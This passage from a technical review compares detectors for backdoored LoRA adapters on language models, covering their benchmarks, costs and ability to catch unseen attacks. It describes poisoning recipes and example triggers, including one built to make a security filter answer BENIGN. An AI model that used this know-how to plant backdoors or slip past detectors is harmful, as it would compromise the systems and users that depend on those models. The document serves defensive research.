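Here yᵢ is +1 for a poisoned adapter and −1 for a clean one, and w·zᵢ is the weighted sum of adapter i's features. The second term is the usual measure of how badly the scores fit the labels. The first term grows with the size of the weights, so training favors many small weights on correlated features over a large weight on one feature that matches the labels by coincidence. This suits Z-PEFT because its features overlap heavily (for example, one is the square of another).

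The constant C sets the balance, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Pitzalis and colleagues tried six values from 0.001 to 100, each with and without extra weight for the rarer class, and chose among the 12 combinations by cross-validation. Cross-validation splits the training set into several parts, trains on all but one, measures the AUROC on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once.

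Z-PEFT was trained and tested on PADBench, a library of 13,300 adapters that Sun and colleagues released with PEFTGuard. For Llama 2 7B, a single detector was trained on adapters pooled from 23 combinations of dataset, attack, LoRA variant and rank. On new adapters from the same combinations, its overall AUROC was 0.9986. Within individual combinations, its AUROC ranged from 0.981 to a perfect 1, which it reached in 15 of them. Separate detectors for four other base models had AUROCs between 0.991 and 1.000.

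### The whole update as input

PEFTGuard multiplies out BA for the query and value projections in every layer and stacks the resulting matrices, without computing any statistics. For Llama 2 7B, this gives 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. The stack has the same form as a digital image, but with 64 channels instead of three for red, green and blue.

The classifier is a neural network that starts with a convolutional layer, which shrinks the array by applying the same small set of weights at many positions across it. Fully connected layers, in which every unit has a separate weight for each input, then use the smaller array to classify the adapter as backdoored or clean. Without the convolution, a fully connected first layer of 100 units would need about 107 billion weights, roughly 15 times as many as the language model has.

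The detector's accuracy depends heavily on how the network shrinks its input. Sun and colleagues got 98.3% accuracy with the convolutional layer on adapters trained to classify news articles. Accuracy fell to 89.3% when they replaced it with a layer that keeps only the largest value in each region, and to 50%, no better than guessing, with a layer that takes averages. Averaging probably fails because an update's positive and negative entries cancel out.

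Most of the tests used 500 adapters, half of them clean, with 400 for training and validation and 100 for testing. On Llama 2 7B, PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% for each of 11 combinations of dataset and attack. The range was similar for five LoRA variants and seven base models, with a separate classifier trained for each. PEFTGuard also needed few examples, reaching 97% accuracy with 100 training adapters and 100% with 200.

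A perfect score may not mean that a detector recognises working backdoors. In PADBench, the backdoors in the AdaLoRA adapters succeed only 11.2% of the time on average, yet PEFTGuard classified these adapters with 100% accuracy, and Z-PEFT also ranked them perfectly. Sun and colleagues included weak backdoors deliberately, because a model that produces toxic text even occasionally is a risk. But a detector that finds weak backdoors as easily as strong ones may be responding to some other effect of training on poisoned data. Lelle's norm statistic raised the same suspicion, because it rose even when poisoning failed.

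All the high scores in this section come from test adapters made by the same recipes as the training adapters, so the classifier only has to tell apart two groups it has already seen hundreds of examples of.

### What the extra detail costs

Pitzalis and colleagues timed all three methods on news-classification adapters of rank 256, using the five-number version of WSD:

| | WSD | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard |
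|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per adapter | 5 | 49,152 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Size of the training data | not given | 164.1 MiB | about 3.3 TiB |
| Time to prepare and train | 1.45 minutes | 30.7 minutes | 24 hours (limit) |
| Time to score the test set | 0.67 minutes | 13.6 minutes | about 1.22 hours |

At four bytes per number, PEFTGuard's input takes up 4 GiB for each adapter, while Z-PEFT's takes up 192 KiB. Most of PEFTGuard's input is redundant because the multiplied-out updates it contains are computed from the adapter's A and B matrices, which hold about 134 million numbers, an eighth as many.

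The 850 training arrays did not fit in the computer's roughly 120 GiB of memory, so the program had to reload adapters from disk whenever it needed them. PEFTGuard made almost three passes through the training set before it reached the 24-hour limit. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to PEFTGuard, because convolutional networks normally run much faster on graphics processors, and Pitzalis and colleagues list only memory and 56 logical CPU cores for their machines.

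Computing the features takes nearly all of Z-PEFT's time, accounting for 26.8 of the 30.7 minutes for the training set and all but 1.1 seconds of the 13.6 minutes for the test set. Someone who stores the features can retrain the classifier in about four minutes, so trying different banks is quick. WSD scores adapters about 20 times faster than Z-PEFT, but its scores on these adapters were close to random.

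### Which weights can be compared between models?

PEFTGuard's approach only makes sense if a given position in the array means roughly the same thing in every adapter. This is often untrue for complete models, as Huster, Lin and colleagues found in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) when they applied logistic regression directly to their weights.

Their method treats each weight as a possible feature. Since a network can have hundreds of millions of weights, they tested each one individually as a detector and kept the 1,000 with AUROCs farthest from 0.5. They also rescaled each tensor (an array of weights, such as one layer's matrix) and, when all the models came from the same pretrained network, subtracted that network's weights, which leaves the equivalent of ΔW. The detector had an AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00 in five of six rounds of the TrojAI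 competition. In the sixth, where the test models had different triggers from the training models, its AUROC was 0.52.

The difficulty is that the hidden units in a network have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the positions of the weights but not the function the network computes. Two networks that start from different random weights may learn the same features in a different order, so that the weight in row 5 of one is unrelated to the weight in row 5 of the other.

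Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the values in each tensor from smallest to largest. Sorting discards the position of every weight but makes the order of the units irrelevant. The table gives the AUROC with and without it:

| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 images | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
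| ResNet, CIFAR-100 images | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, street scenes | shared | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, street scenes | shared | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, street scenes | shared | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting fixed the detector in three of the four cases where the models started from random weights. It made results worse when the models came from shared pretrained weights, because the positions then carried useful information. But in two TrojAI rounds with game-playing and control models, which also started from random weights, the unsorted detector did as well as the sorted one (1.00 for both) or slightly better (0.89 against 0.87).

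Adapters on one base model resemble the second group in the table. The base model stays frozen, so row 5 of the query matrix at layer 10 has the same role whichever adapter modifies it. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) notes that reordering the rows and columns of a LoRA update generally changes what the adapted model does.

Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, explain how much comparisons between LoRA updates depend on a shared base model. They studied CLIP, a family of models that connect images with text. An attention head compares query and key vectors by their dot product, which stays the same if both vectors rotate together, so two base models can do the same computation in differently rotated coordinates. They prove that if each model's coordinates are random and independent, the updates that two base models learn for the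 same task have an expected cosine similarity of zero (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, the typical similarity would be below 0.01 if the updates were spread evenly over the heads.

Adapters for a single base model share the same coordinates, and training runs on the same task start with the same gradient, so their updates tend to point in related directions. The proof of this similarity covers only a simplified version of training, but in experiments the similarity was strong enough to identify an adapter's base model. A detector that uses raw entries can therefore learn patterns that recur across adapters for one base model, but there is little reason to expect those patterns in adapters for another.

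### Why A and B are ambiguous when BA is not

A shared base model does not make the stored matrices A and B comparable. For any invertible r by r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

so infinitely many pairs of matrices produce the same update. At rank 1, for instance, B could be the column (2, 4) and A the row (3, 1), or B could be (20, 40) and A (0.3, 0.1). Both pairs give an update with rows (6, 2) and (12, 4), and the adapted model behaves identically. At higher ranks, G can also mix the columns of B with each other. Since every training run normally starts from different random numbers in A, two runs that learn nearly the same update can store it in matrices that look unrelated.

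Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this ambiguity in *W2T*. They trained classifiers to infer from an adapter's weights which attributes, such as facial features, were present in its training images. Three standard neural networks that took A and B directly had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.61, while GL-net and W2T, which both account for the ambiguity, reached about 0.90. GL-net is a network that Putterman and colleagues designed to give the same answer for every equivalent pair of A and B. W2T first converts each update into its singular values and directions. The gap was smaller for predicting an adapter's accuracy on science questions. Predictions from raw A and B had correlations of 0.72 to 0.92 with the true accuracy, compared with 0.99 for W2T. Raw factors can therefore be informative, but a classifier that uses them has to learn to ignore differences that have no effect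 on the model.

All three backdoor detectors avoid the problem, because PEFTGuard works on BA itself and the statistics in WSD and Z-PEFT depend only on BA. But singular values discard some information that affects behaviour. Putterman and colleagues note that reversing the sign of one factor turns ΔW into −ΔW, which can ruin the adapted model but leaves every singular value unchanged. Z-PEFT therefore cannot distinguish ΔW from −ΔW.

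W2T's representation keeps the directions as well as the singular values. It describes the query and value updates of a rank-16 adapter on Llama 2 7B without loss in about 8.4 million numbers, 128 times fewer than PEFTGuard uses. Han and colleagues tested it on predicting adapters' attributes and accuracy and finding similar adapters, but not on detecting backdoors.

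## Which adapters must the detector be trained on?

PEFTGuard, WSD and Z-PEFT all learn from clean and poisoned adapters that researchers trained and labelled for the purpose. A classifier will use any difference between the two groups that helps it predict the labels, so the groups should differ, as far as possible, only in whether their adapters contain a backdoor.

### Sampling backdoors at random

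This recipe comes from *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which applied it to complete neural networks. The method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), trains thousands of small "shadow models", half of them backdoored, runs each one on ten inputs, and fits a classifier to the outputs. Training adjusts the ten inputs together with the classifier, so that the outputs better distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

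The defender doesn't know which backdoor the attacker will use, so Xu and colleagues draw a new one at random for every backdoored shadow model. They call this jumbo learning. For images and sound, the trigger changes an input x into

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)t + αx)

The mask m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern, and α is its transparency. Where m = 1, a pixel of 0.2 with a trigger value of 1.0 and α = 0.5 becomes 0.6. With α = 0, the pattern replaces that part of the image, and with a mask of all ones and a high α, it covers the whole image faintly. The attacker's label and the poisoning rate, between 5% and 50%, are also random. For film reviews, the trigger is a random phrase of one or two words.

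For each task, Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models on a data set 2% the size of the original training set. The clean shadow models classified 39% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 61% for the models under test, but they were good enough to train a detector. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.97 over nine combinations of task and attack. It also stayed above about 0.89 for triggers in shapes that the randomly generated training triggers never took, such as an apple or a heart. Training all the shadow models for handwritten digits took about 14 hours on one graphics card.

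Jumbo learning is harder to apply to adapters for language models. Its formula describes triggers that overwrite or tint part of an input, but a grammatical structure or a biblical style has no mask or pattern. A defender would need a separate generator for each kind of trigger, and would still have to anticipate each kind. MNTD itself also did badly on adapters that write free text. Sun and colleagues found that it correctly classified 88% of sentiment adapters but only 51% of instruction-following ones.

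### What the existing banks contain

PADBench, the library that Sun and colleagues built, is the largest bank of backdoored adapters. Adding up its inventory gives these totals:

| Part of the bank | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and news, four attacks each | 500 | 2,000 |
| Question answering, fixed sentence | 250 | 250 |
| Instructions, trigger word "SolidGoldMagikarp" | 250 | 250 |
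| Instructions, sentence containing "Manchester United" | 4,150 | 4,150 |
| Film reviews on RoBERTa, fixed sentence | 250 | 250 |
| Image and vision-language models | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 5,900 | 7,400 |

The "Manchester United" adapters make up 62% of the bank. They cover six base models, five LoRA variants and nine ranks, which is nearly all of PADBench's variety in those respects, but they share a single dataset and a single kind of trigger. Jumbo learning draws a new backdoor for each model, whereas PADBench mostly repeats each attack 250 times on different samples of the data, so a classifier trained on one of these sets of adapters is exposed to only one attack.

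The clean and backdoored adapters are otherwise fairly similar. Sun and colleagues draw random subsets of a task's data, poison 5% of the examples for the backdoored group, and train one adapter on each subset. The film-review adapters average 97.0% accuracy when clean and between 96.0% and 97.3% when poisoned, so a detector could not separate them by accuracy. The backdoors vary much more in strength. For example, the attacks on Flan-T5-XL succeed only 47.9% of the time on average.

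PADBench lists no language-model adapters that change the MLP projections, although Lelle found in a patching experiment that a backdoor worked mainly through those projections. Results on PADBench therefore can't show that the same spectral traces appear in MLP updates, as Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge.

The WSD bank is much smaller. For each base model, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fit the classifier and choose its threshold on the same 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then test on another 50 of each. The same two triggers appear in both sets, so the test measures whether the detector recognises new adapters with familiar triggers. The revised paper calls its banks "matched" because all three base models get the same mix of adapters, not because each poisoned adapter has a clean counterpart.

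### How many adapters are enough?

Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on 100 to 360 adapters, half of them clean, and kept the test set fixed. Its accuracy was 97% with 100 training adapters and 100% with 200.

All of these adapters were rank-256 LoRAs on Llama 2 7B with the "Manchester United" trigger. The curve therefore shows how many examples PEFTGuard needs to detect one known attack on one base model, and a defender covering many attacks would probably need more. The test set had only about 100 adapters, so even a perfect score would leave a true error rate of up to about 3% plausible.

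MNTD got good results on two image tasks with 128 clean and 128 backdoored shadow models, and its accuracy kept rising as Xu and colleagues added more. Each backdoored model had a different backdoor, so adding models also added variety. Adding another 100 models with the same attack would help much less.

### From 97% to 100%

The first version of the WSD paper reports an accuracy of 97%, measured on 100 test adapters. It describes an evaluation on 500 adapters, but those 500 are the calibration bank. The detector wrongly flagged one of the 50 clean test adapters, so its false positive rate is exactly 2%, although Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report less than 2% in their abstract.

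The revised version uses 20 features instead of five and reports 100% accuracy. For Llama 3.2 3B, the only base model in both versions, this is an improvement of three adapters in 100. If the two detectors were equally accurate and the test sets independent, all three errors would come from the same detector about a quarter of the time. A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean test adapters could still wrongly flag nearly 6% of clean adapters in general.

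The first version also contains a worked example with inconsistent numbers. It describes a poisoned adapter with a largest singular value of 8.5 and a concentration of 0.92, so its singular values must add up to 8.5 / 0.92 = 9.24. The Frobenius norm cannot exceed that sum, but the example gives it as 12.3. The error may not have affected the experiments, but it makes the example unsuitable for checking an implementation.

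More seriously, neither version names the data used to train the poisoned adapters. The clean ones come from eight datasets, including general instructions, school arithmetic, programming and reading comprehension. If the poisoned ones all came from one of these, or from a ninth, the detector could score 100% by recognising the dataset. The test set wouldn't reveal this if its adapters came from the same sources.

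Some evidence does suggest that the detector responds to the backdoor itself. In heavily poisoned adapters, the strongest direction promotes tokens related to "HACK", which a difference between datasets would not explain. But those tokens almost never appeared at a 1% poisoning rate, and a third of the poisoned calibration adapters have that rate. If the test set has a similar mix, the detector must be using something else to catch the weakly poisoned adapters, which could be a subtler trace of the backdoor or a difference in the training data. The same doubt applies to the poor results that Pitzalis and colleagues got from WSD on PADBench, because a detector that had learned to recognise datasets would also fail on a new bank.

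### Other differences a classifier could learn

Poisoning often changes the amount of training data. In jumbo learning, Xu and colleagues add the poisoned copies to the clean set, so at a 50% rate a backdoored model trains on one and a half times as many examples as a clean one. If both kinds of model make the same number of passes through their data, the backdoored models train for longer. In a LoRA adapter, the matrix B starts at zero, so longer training will usually produce a larger update whether or not the extra examples plant a backdoor. Lelle avoided this by giving every adapter the same number of training steps.

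A detector could also separate the groups by their random seeds. The rows of BA are combinations of the rows of A, and A starts from random numbers. Two adapters with the same seed start with the same A and may still resemble each other after training. If a script trained all the clean adapters with one seed and all the poisoned ones with another, PEFTGuard could learn to recognise the seeds from the raw entries of BA. WSD and Z-PEFT would be less affected because they use singular values, which carry no information about direction.

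The attacker's chosen output may matter more than either. In PADBench's film-review and news adapters, the backdoor produces "positive" or "World", which are ordinary answers that clean adapters also give. In the question-answering adapters it produces "idiot", and in the instruction-following ones it produces toxic text. Pitzalis and colleagues report that, on familiar attacks, Z-PEFT had a perfect AUROC in 14 of the 15 combinations with abusive output, including the AdaLoRA adapters whose backdoors rarely work. Its AUROC was perfect in only one of the eight combinations with ordinary labels and ranged from 0.981 to 0.999 in the others.

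The gap is small, and the tasks differ in other ways, but we would expect a gap like this if the detector partly recognises adapters that have learned to write abuse. A detector like that would miss a backdoor whose output looks harmless, such as the one that makes Lelle's security filter answer BENIGN.

### A matched bank

A defender could rule out most of these explanations by training adapters in sets of four. In Lelle's example, each set would start from the same 546 prompts and add 25 copies of injection prompts in one of four ways:

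| The 25 added copies | Trigger phrase | Label | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | no | INJECTION | no |
| With the phrase | yes | INJECTION | no |
| Relabelled | no | BENIGN | no |
| With the phrase and relabelled | yes | BENIGN | yes |

All four adapters would have the same seed, rank, number of steps and order of examples. The second adapter sees the trigger as often as the poisoned one, but learns nothing harmful from it. The third has to fit the same number of contradictory labels without any phrase that explains them. If a statistic has the values S₁ to S₄ in the four adapters, then

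S₄ − S₃ − S₂ + S₁

measures what the phrase and the wrong label do together, beyond the sum of their separate effects. For Lelle's spread of norms, a high S₃ would mean that the statistic responds to contradictory labels. If only S₄ is high, the backdoor is a much better explanation.

The bank would need many such sets, with different tasks, triggers and outputs, because a detector has to find the backdoor's effect among much larger differences between tasks. All four members of a set should go together into either the training data or the test data, so that the classifier isn't tested on near-copies of adapters it has already seen. The defender should also measure each backdoor's success rate and keep failed attempts separate from working backdoors, since an adapter can be trained on poisoned data, and labeled "poisoned", without learning the backdoor.

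The clean group should also include adapters with harmless conditional behaviour, such as answering in French whenever the prompt is in French, or returning a table whenever the prompt begins with "TABLE:". These are hard negatives, clean examples that closely resemble poisoned ones. Inside the model, "TABLE:" may work much like a backdoor trigger. Its publisher has documented it and the result is harmless, but the documentation isn't in the weights. A detector might therefore be unable to tell the two apart unless the attacker's output is itself unusual. Including these adapters in a test bank would reveal this problem before the detector raises false alarms on a public repository.

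A hundred sets of four plus 100 hard negatives would make 500 adapters, as many as WSD's calibration bank for one base model. None of the banks described above follows this design, which is inferred from their weaknesses. Its effect on detection is unknown, but accuracy would probably fall because a matched bank removes differences that may now be helping the classifiers.

### Can a detector do without poisoned examples?

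A defender who trains only on clean adapters doesn't have to guess the attack. The detector learns what clean adapters look like and flags anything too different. Xu and colleagues tested this idea with a "one-class" version of MNTD. It learns a score and a cut-off from clean shadow models alone, pushing the cut-off as high as it can while keeping most of their scores above it. The table compares its AUROC with that of the full method:

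| Task | Trigger | Clean models only | Clean and backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | patch | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digits | blended | 0.50 or less | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 images | patch | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 images | blended | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Speech commands | patch | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Speech commands | blended | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Electricity use | patch | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Electricity use | blended | 1.00 | 1.00 |
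| Film reviews | phrase | 0.50 or less | 0.89 |

The one-class detector nearly matched the full one on electricity data but did no better than chance on film reviews, the only language task. Xu and colleagues leave the reason for future work. One likely difficulty is that clean models vary in many ways, and without backdoored examples the detector can't learn which kinds of variation to ignore.

The first version of WSD standardised each statistic against 400 clean adapters, but still used poisoned ones to set the weights and the threshold. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues warn that detection may suffer if the clean reference bank is unrepresentative or contains poisoned adapters. On a public repository, a clean adapter for an unfamiliar task could look as unusual as a backdoored one. Khilar's trigger-recovery method succeeded with only a handful of clean models for comparison, but it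 scores individual tokens, so the trigger only had to stand out from the rest of the vocabulary.

Comparing adapters with each other can replace labels when many of them come from the same training run. Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026), in *INDEXGUARD*, do this for federated learning, in which several clients train an adapter on private data and a server repeatedly combines their updates. Each client sends the positions of the K entries that changed most, without their values. The server then computes the overlap between every two clients:

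overlap = |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / K

Here Sᵢ is client i's set of positions. If K is 4 and two clients send {1, 4, 7, 9} and {1, 4, 7, 12}, their overlap is 3/4. Clients that train the same backdoor should overlap more with each other than with honest clients, so the server groups clients by overlap and excludes the suspicious group before combining the updates. Dogani and colleagues report that this sharply separates honest from backdoored clients, often in early rounds.

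The method mainly assumes that the attackers share a trigger. Dogani and colleagues justify this by showing that attacks with a shared trigger are more effective. With three attackers among ten clients, the shared-trigger attack succeeded about 83% of the time by the fifth round and nearly 99% by the ninth. When each attacker used a different kind of trigger, the average success rate was 33% after ten rounds.

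None of these conditions hold in a public repository. Its adapters have different tasks and starting points, and many pairs of A and B give the same update, so position 5,000 in one file may not correspond to position 5,000 in another. If a lone attacker uploads one poisoned adapter, the server also has no second copy of the backdoor to compare it with.

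## Does the detector catch triggers and attacks it was not trained on?

PEFTGuard, WSD and Z-PEFT scored near-perfectly on adapters whose triggers were already in the training bank. A real attacker chooses the trigger, so a defender needs to know how well a detector works on unfamiliar ones. The easiest test uses new adapters with a trigger from the training bank. A harder test changes the trigger but keeps its type, for example by replacing one fixed sentence with another. The hardest test changes the type of attack, for example from a fixed sentence to a biblical writing style.

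### Which tests did each study run?

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues ran only the easiest test, in which the training bank and the test set contain the same two triggers. They did not train on one trigger and test on the other, though they could have, and they leave other attack strategies to future work.

Sun and colleagues and Pitzalis and colleagues ran the easiest and hardest tests, but not the intermediate one, in which the detector has seen the type of attack but not the trigger. In PADBench's news classifiers, InsertSent, Syntactic and StyleBkd each use a single fixed trigger. RIPPLES has five trigger words, but it picks one at random for each poisoned example, so every adapter learns all five. Nobody knows, then, whether a detector trained on InsertSent's sentence about a 3D film would catch a backdoor triggered by a sentence about the weather. PADBench's question-answering adapters,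 whose trigger is "no cross, no crown", would allow a rough version of this test, but neither group reports one.

A detector should handle a new trigger phrase more easily than a new type of attack, though this isn't guaranteed. The original backdoor responded to almost any RFC citation, but when Lelle replaced the citation with "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the new backdoor responded only to close variants of that phrase. Lelle tested these adapters only with a detector that runs the model on prompts, and reports no weight statistics for them.

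Xu and colleagues ran both of the harder tests, but on complete networks for images and tabular data. Besides the unfamiliar trigger shapes, they tried backdoors with a different goal. The training backdoors all sent triggered inputs to a single label. The new ones moved each label to the next (a 3 became a 4), and MNTD still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. It also scored between 0.93 and 1.00 on two attacks that don't poison the original training data. One designs a trigger for a finished model and retrains the model to respond to it, and the other plants a backdoor that stays inactive until someone fine-tunes the model. However, MNTD had trained on thousands of small networks, each with its own randomly drawn backdoor, which is far more variety than any bank of adapters has.

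### Training on one attack and testing on another

The most direct evidence for adapters comes from news classifiers on Llama 2 7B. PADBench has four attacks for this task, which gives 12 pairs of a training attack and a different test attack. The average AUROC over these pairs was 0.872 for Z-PEFT, 0.815 for PEFTGuard and 0.479 for WSD. The WSD result is weak evidence about transfer, because the five-number version that Pitzalis and colleagues used was close to chance even on the attack it was trained on.

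In the table below, each cell gives the AUROC of Z-PEFT first and PEFTGuard second:

| Trained on | Tested on InsertSent | Tested on RIPPLES | Tested on Syntactic | Tested on StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.999 / 0.996 | 0.829 / 0.851 | 0.917 / 0.892 | 0.882 / 0.965 |
| RIPPLES | 0.903 / 0.670 | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.776 / 0.722 | 0.894 / 0.662 |
| Syntactic | 0.880 / 0.845 | 0.601 / 0.828 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.959 / 0.986 |
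| StyleBkd | 0.952 / 0.718 | 0.872 / 0.795 | 0.996 / 0.849 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

The PEFTGuard figures come from Sun and colleagues' own results. Pitzalis and colleagues reprint them with the training and test attacks swapped, which changes individual comparisons but not the averages. With the swap corrected, Z-PEFT is still ahead in eight of the 12 pairs.

Transfer between two attacks is often much better in one direction than in the other. PEFTGuard reached 0.965 on StyleBkd after training on InsertSent, but only 0.718 on InsertSent after training on StyleBkd. Z-PEFT scored 0.776 on Syntactic after training on RIPPLES, and 0.601 on RIPPLES after training on Syntactic.

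An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two statistics vary independently among adapters, each with a standard deviation of 1. Both attacks raise the second statistic by 2, but attack A also raises the first by 4. A linear detector trained on B uses only the second statistic and separates A's adapters from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.92. A detector trained on A gives the first statistic twice the weight of the second. Because attack B doesn't change the first statistic, that weight only adds noise, and the AUROC on B's adapters is 0.74.

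The best attack to train on also depends on the detector, so a defender can't pick one attack as a good substitute for the rest. Z-PEFT did best after training on StyleBkd, with an average of 0.940 on the other three attacks. PEFTGuard did best after training on InsertSent, with 0.903, and worst after training on RIPPLES, with 0.685.

The clean half of every test consists of adapters for a task the detector already knows, because the four news attacks share one set of 250 clean adapters. This makes the tests easier than real screening. They measure whether the detector can tell an unfamiliar backdoor from familiar clean adapters, but not how often it would flag unfamiliar clean adapters by mistake.

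### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on InsertSent and tested it on RIPPLES. Its AUROC was 0.851, but its accuracy was only 54.33%, when always giving the same answer would score 50%. AUROC can be high while accuracy is low because only accuracy depends on the classification threshold.

Suppose four clean adapters score 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, and four adapters with an unfamiliar backdoor score 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.60. If each clean adapter is paired with each poisoned one, the poisoned adapter scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, an AUROC of 0.875. A threshold of 0.5 may have suited the training attack perfectly, but the unfamiliar backdoor raises scores less, so this threshold catches only one of the four poisoned adapters and accuracy is 62.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would catch all four with one false alarm, raising accuracy to 87.5%.

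PEFTGuard's errors probably have this form. When tested on InsertSent, with clean adapters from the same set, it labelled over 98% of adapters correctly. If it again labelled nearly all the clean adapters correctly, its 54.33% accuracy on RIPPLES means it caught only about 9% of the RIPPLES adapters. Its accuracy was between 50% and 64.33% for 11 of the 12 pairs of training and test attacks, and 95.33% when it was trained on Syntactic and tested on StyleBkd.

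A defender has no examples of a new attack to use in correcting the threshold. They can instead set it using clean adapters alone, for instance so that the detector flags 5% of them. The share of poisoned adapters this would catch depends on the shape of the score distributions. If the scores of clean and poisoned adapters followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 43% of the poisoned adapters at an AUROC of 0.85 and about 72% at an AUROC of 0.943.

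Z-PEFT has the same unsolved problem, but its published accuracies don't show it because the threshold used to calculate them depends on knowing how many test adapters are backdoored. These accuracies can't be compared with those Sun and colleagues report for PEFTGuard, which had to use its own threshold.

### Training on three attacks and testing on the fourth

A defender would normally train on every known attack. Pitzalis and colleagues simulated this by training on three of the four news attacks and testing on the remaining one. Z-PEFT averaged 0.943, PEFTGuard 0.840 and WSD 0.468.

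Pitzalis and colleagues cut off PEFTGuard's training at 24 hours, so the version in this comparison was weak. It did worse on every held-out attack than Sun and colleagues' version had done after training on the best single attack. On StyleBkd, for example, it scored 0.884 after training on three attacks, while Sun and colleagues' version scored 0.986 after training on Syntactic alone.

Sun and colleagues had already run the same kind of test with an improved PEFTGuard, and Pitzalis and colleagues leave those results out of their comparison. The table puts them side by side:

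| Held-out attack | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | WSD | PEFTGuard, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 | 0.922 |
| RIPPLES | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 | 0.946 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 | 0.993 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 | 0.989 |
| Average | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.468 | 0.963 |

The improved version did better than Z-PEFT on two attacks, equally well on one and worse on one. It also labelled 90% to 95% of the adapters correctly without being given the number of poisoned ones.

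The improvement combines two techniques. One is a training objective that Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020). A neural network turns each adapter into a list of numbers, z, before it makes its decision. The objective pushes adapters with the same label towards similar lists and adapters with different labels towards different ones. In the notation of *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025), the loss for adapter a is

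L(a) = −(1/|P(a)|) × Σₚ log [ exp(s(zₐ, zₚ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zₐ, zⱼ)) ]

Here s measures similarity, p runs over P(a), the set of other adapters in the batch with the same label as a, and j runs over every adapter in the batch except a. For example, a batch might contain two poisoned adapters, one from RIPPLES and one from Syntactic, and two clean ones. If the RIPPLES adapter has a similarity of 0 to all three others, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. If its similarity to the Syntactic adapter rises to 2, the fraction becomes e² / (e² + 2) = 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.24.

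The adapters are labeled only "clean" or "poisoned", so the network has to find something that poisoned adapters share across attacks, whereas an ordinary classifier could learn a separate sign for each attack. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (2023) gives a similar reason to expect better results on unfamiliar data. Better results are only an expectation here, because an unseen attack may lack whatever the training attacks share.

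The other technique is to train three classifiers on the same data and average their corresponding weights to make one classifier. *Model soups* (2022) reports that averaging several fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model often produces a better model that takes no longer to run than a single version. Averaging networks that started from different random weights could produce one that works badly, because their features may not line up, so the three classifiers should have the same starting weights.

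Sun and colleagues measured what each ingredient contributes when Syntactic is the held-out attack:

| Trained on | Contrastive loss | Models averaged | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent, RIPPLES | yes | 3 | 50% | 0.815 |
| RIPPLES, StyleBkd | yes | 3 | 57% | 0.971 |
| InsertSent, StyleBkd | yes | 3 | 59% | 0.973 |
| All three | yes | none | 68% | 0.972 |
| All three | no | 3 | 74% | 0.936 |
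| All three | yes | 2 | 85% | 0.988 |
| All three | yes | 3 | 91% | 0.993 |

Averaging mainly improves the threshold. With the contrastive loss and all three attacks, it raised accuracy from 68% to 91%, but AUROC only from 0.972 to 0.993. Sun and colleagues don't explain why.

The ranking depends mostly on whether StyleBkd is in the training bank. The AUROC was 0.815 without it and at least 0.936 with it. This makes sense because StyleBkd and Syntactic both rewrite the whole text, whereas RIPPLES and InsertSent insert something into it, so leaving out one attack usually leaves a similar one in the training bank. The top row is the only result in which the improved PEFTGuard was trained on insertion attacks alone and tested on a rewriting attack, and at its own threshold it did no better than guessing.

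The two sets of results can be compared only roughly. Both use the same base model, task and four attacks from PADBench, and AUROC doesn't depend on how either group chose a threshold. But the groups ran their experiments separately and may have divided the adapters differently. Sun and colleagues' news test set has about 100 adapters, so with a measured accuracy of 91%, the true value could be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. They also tested several variations of their recipe on the Syntactic attack, and if they chose the final one because it did well there, the score of 0.993 is somewhat too high. The difference between averages of 0.943 and 0.963 is too small to show which detector is better. The comparison does rule out the limits of PEFTGuard's design as the reason for Z-PEFT's ten-point lead over the 24-hour version. Z-PEFT's clear advantage is that it reaches similar scores with half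 an hour of training.

### Why more variety can hurt

Pitzalis and colleagues then widened Z-PEFT's training bank to include other tasks, ranks and LoRA variants. The table compares three training banks, all tested on a held-out news attack:

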